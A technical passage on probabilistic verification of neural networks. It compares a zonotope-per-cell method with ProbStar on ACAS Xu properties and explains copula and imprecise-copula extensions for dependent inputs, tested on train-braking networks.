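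The larger test uses the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with an independent truncated Gaussian distribution for each of the five inputs. Property 2 concerns how often the first output is larger than all the others. The method divides the inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 focal elements, which makes 600,000 combinations. The test compares the method with ProbStar, an earlier tool that can either approximate the sets of network outputs or compute them exactly.

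| Property, network | Zonotope per cell | Time | ProbStar, approximate sets | Time | ProbStar, exact sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1-6 | [0, 0.0200] | 46 s | [0.000003, 0.0528] | 207 s | 0.000019 | 1,424 s |
| 2, 2-2 | [0.0042, 0.0809] | 48 s | [0.0195, 0.0940] | 299 s | 0.0354 | 2,103 s |
| 2, 2-9 | [0, 0.0775] | 51 s | [0.0003, 0.1070] | 505 s | 0.0010 | 4,561 s |
| 2, 3-6 | [0.0167, 0.1111] | 52 s | [0.0208, 0.1069] | 452 s | 0.0336 | 5,224 s |
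| 2, 5-3 | [0, 0.0394] | 40 s | [1.6 × 10⁻⁹, 0.0326] | 140 s | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 419 s |
| 3, 1-7 | [1, 1] | 0.25 s | [0.9801, 0.9804] | 4.7 s | 0.9769 | 3.6 s |
| 4, 1-9 | [1, 1] | 0.2 s | [0.9796, 0.9800] | 3.6 s | 0.9892 | 3.6 s |

On the property 2 rows, the new method is 3 to 10 times faster than ProbStar with approximate sets, and its bounds are about equally tight. The real speed difference is larger, because the ProbStar times come from a faster computer that used several cores.

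ProbStar's probabilities are numerical estimates even when its sets are exact. In the last two rows, its single value lies outside the interval from its other setting, which could not happen if both results were guaranteed. The zonotope bounds are guaranteed but weak for rare events. The upper bound is about 1,000 times ProbStar's estimate on network 1-6 and more than 20 million times its estimate on network 5-3. Showing that a network fails at most once in a thousand runs would require far finer cells in the regions where the zonotopes still allow the event.

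Goubault and colleagues also tried choosing the cells automatically, starting from a single cell and refining the inputs that matter most. For network 1-6, this took 112 seconds, including all the refinement steps, and gave the bounds [0, 0.0276].

### Copulas for dependent inputs

Multiplying weights is correct only if the network's inputs are independent. In a program, they often depend on each other because earlier lines compute several of them from the same draw. A copula describes this dependence separately from the distributions of the individual variables. For two variables with cumulative distributions F₁ and F₂, it is a function C with

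P(X₁ ≤ s and X₂ ≤ t) = C(F₁(s), F₂(t)).

For independent variables, C(u, v) = uv. If the second variable never falls as the first rises, as with x and y in the running program, C(u, v) = min(u, v). This copula and the distributions of x and y determine the distribution of d, which gives the exact answer 1/8.

The implemented method assumes a known copula for the inputs. It uses this copula to find the probability of every combination of focal elements, propagates them through each layer with interval arithmetic, and adds up the probabilities that reach each combination of output intervals. This gives a new copula for the layer's outputs. An index map records which input combinations contribute to each output interval.

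Goubault and colleagues tested this version on the small network above and on networks that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. The train networks have one to eight layers of sigmoid units. Their inputs are the positions of two trains and a speed. One scenario requires the first position to be greater than the second, a dependence that separate distributions for the two positions cannot express.

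On the small network, the copula removed most of the error of plain structures. But with a normal input distribution and only 10 focal elements, the copula gave [0, 0.98], while plain structures gave [0, 0.27]. A likely cause is the treatment of ReLU, which sends all negative values to 0. The method has to merge every focal element that contains such values, which loosens the bounds considerably when there are few elements. Interval arithmetic also brings back the wrapping effect, which gets worse with depth.

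*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) extends the theory to copulas that are only partly known. An imprecise copula consists of a lower and an upper bound on C. The weights of the focal elements also become intervals, which makes each distribution an interval belief structure.

For example, the method calculates the probability that both variables lie above their medians as 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + C(1/2, 1/2), which equals C(1/2, 1/2). If nothing is known about the dependence, this value can be anywhere between the Fréchet bounds, 0 and 1/2. If the variables are independent, it is exactly 1/4. An imprecise copula can express any state of knowledge between these two cases. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that their rules for affine layers and activation functions remain sound.

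The paper contains no experiments and leaves the implementation to future work, so the results for the small network and the trains support only the version with a known copula. The practical precision of the imprecise version is still unknown. The computation required by the paper's method grows exponentially with the number of units per layer, and the number of focal elements also grows exponentially after each affine step.

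### Which results still refer to the input

Probabilistic affine forms and GuBPI's linear expressions keep the link between the output y and the input x by expressing results in terms of named random draws. If a later program line subtracts x from y, part of y can cancel. A p-box or Dempster–Shafer structure for y describes how often y is large but not for which x, so it cannot give a tight bound on y − x.

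The method with one zonotope per input cell keeps the link between inputs and outputs during the analysis, because each zonotope comes from a known cell and still contains that cell's noise symbols. Its final step keeps only the distributions of the outputs and the probabilities of output properties. The copula methods return the outputs' distributions and the dependence among the outputs, but not their dependence on the inputs. Goubault and colleagues list explicit input–output structures as future work.

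A program analyser could work around this by making x an extra output. Since x + 1 is never negative in the running example, a unit that computes ReLU(x + 1) passes x + 1 through a layer unchanged. The network then outputs y and x + 1, and d = y − x is a linear function of the two. With zonotopes and a cell boundary at 0, d is exact on every cell, so the analysis proves that P(d < 0) is 0. With focal intervals, a cell of positive x still gives an interval for d that extends below 0, and the upper bound on P(d < 0) stays at 1/2 or more even if the copula is exact.
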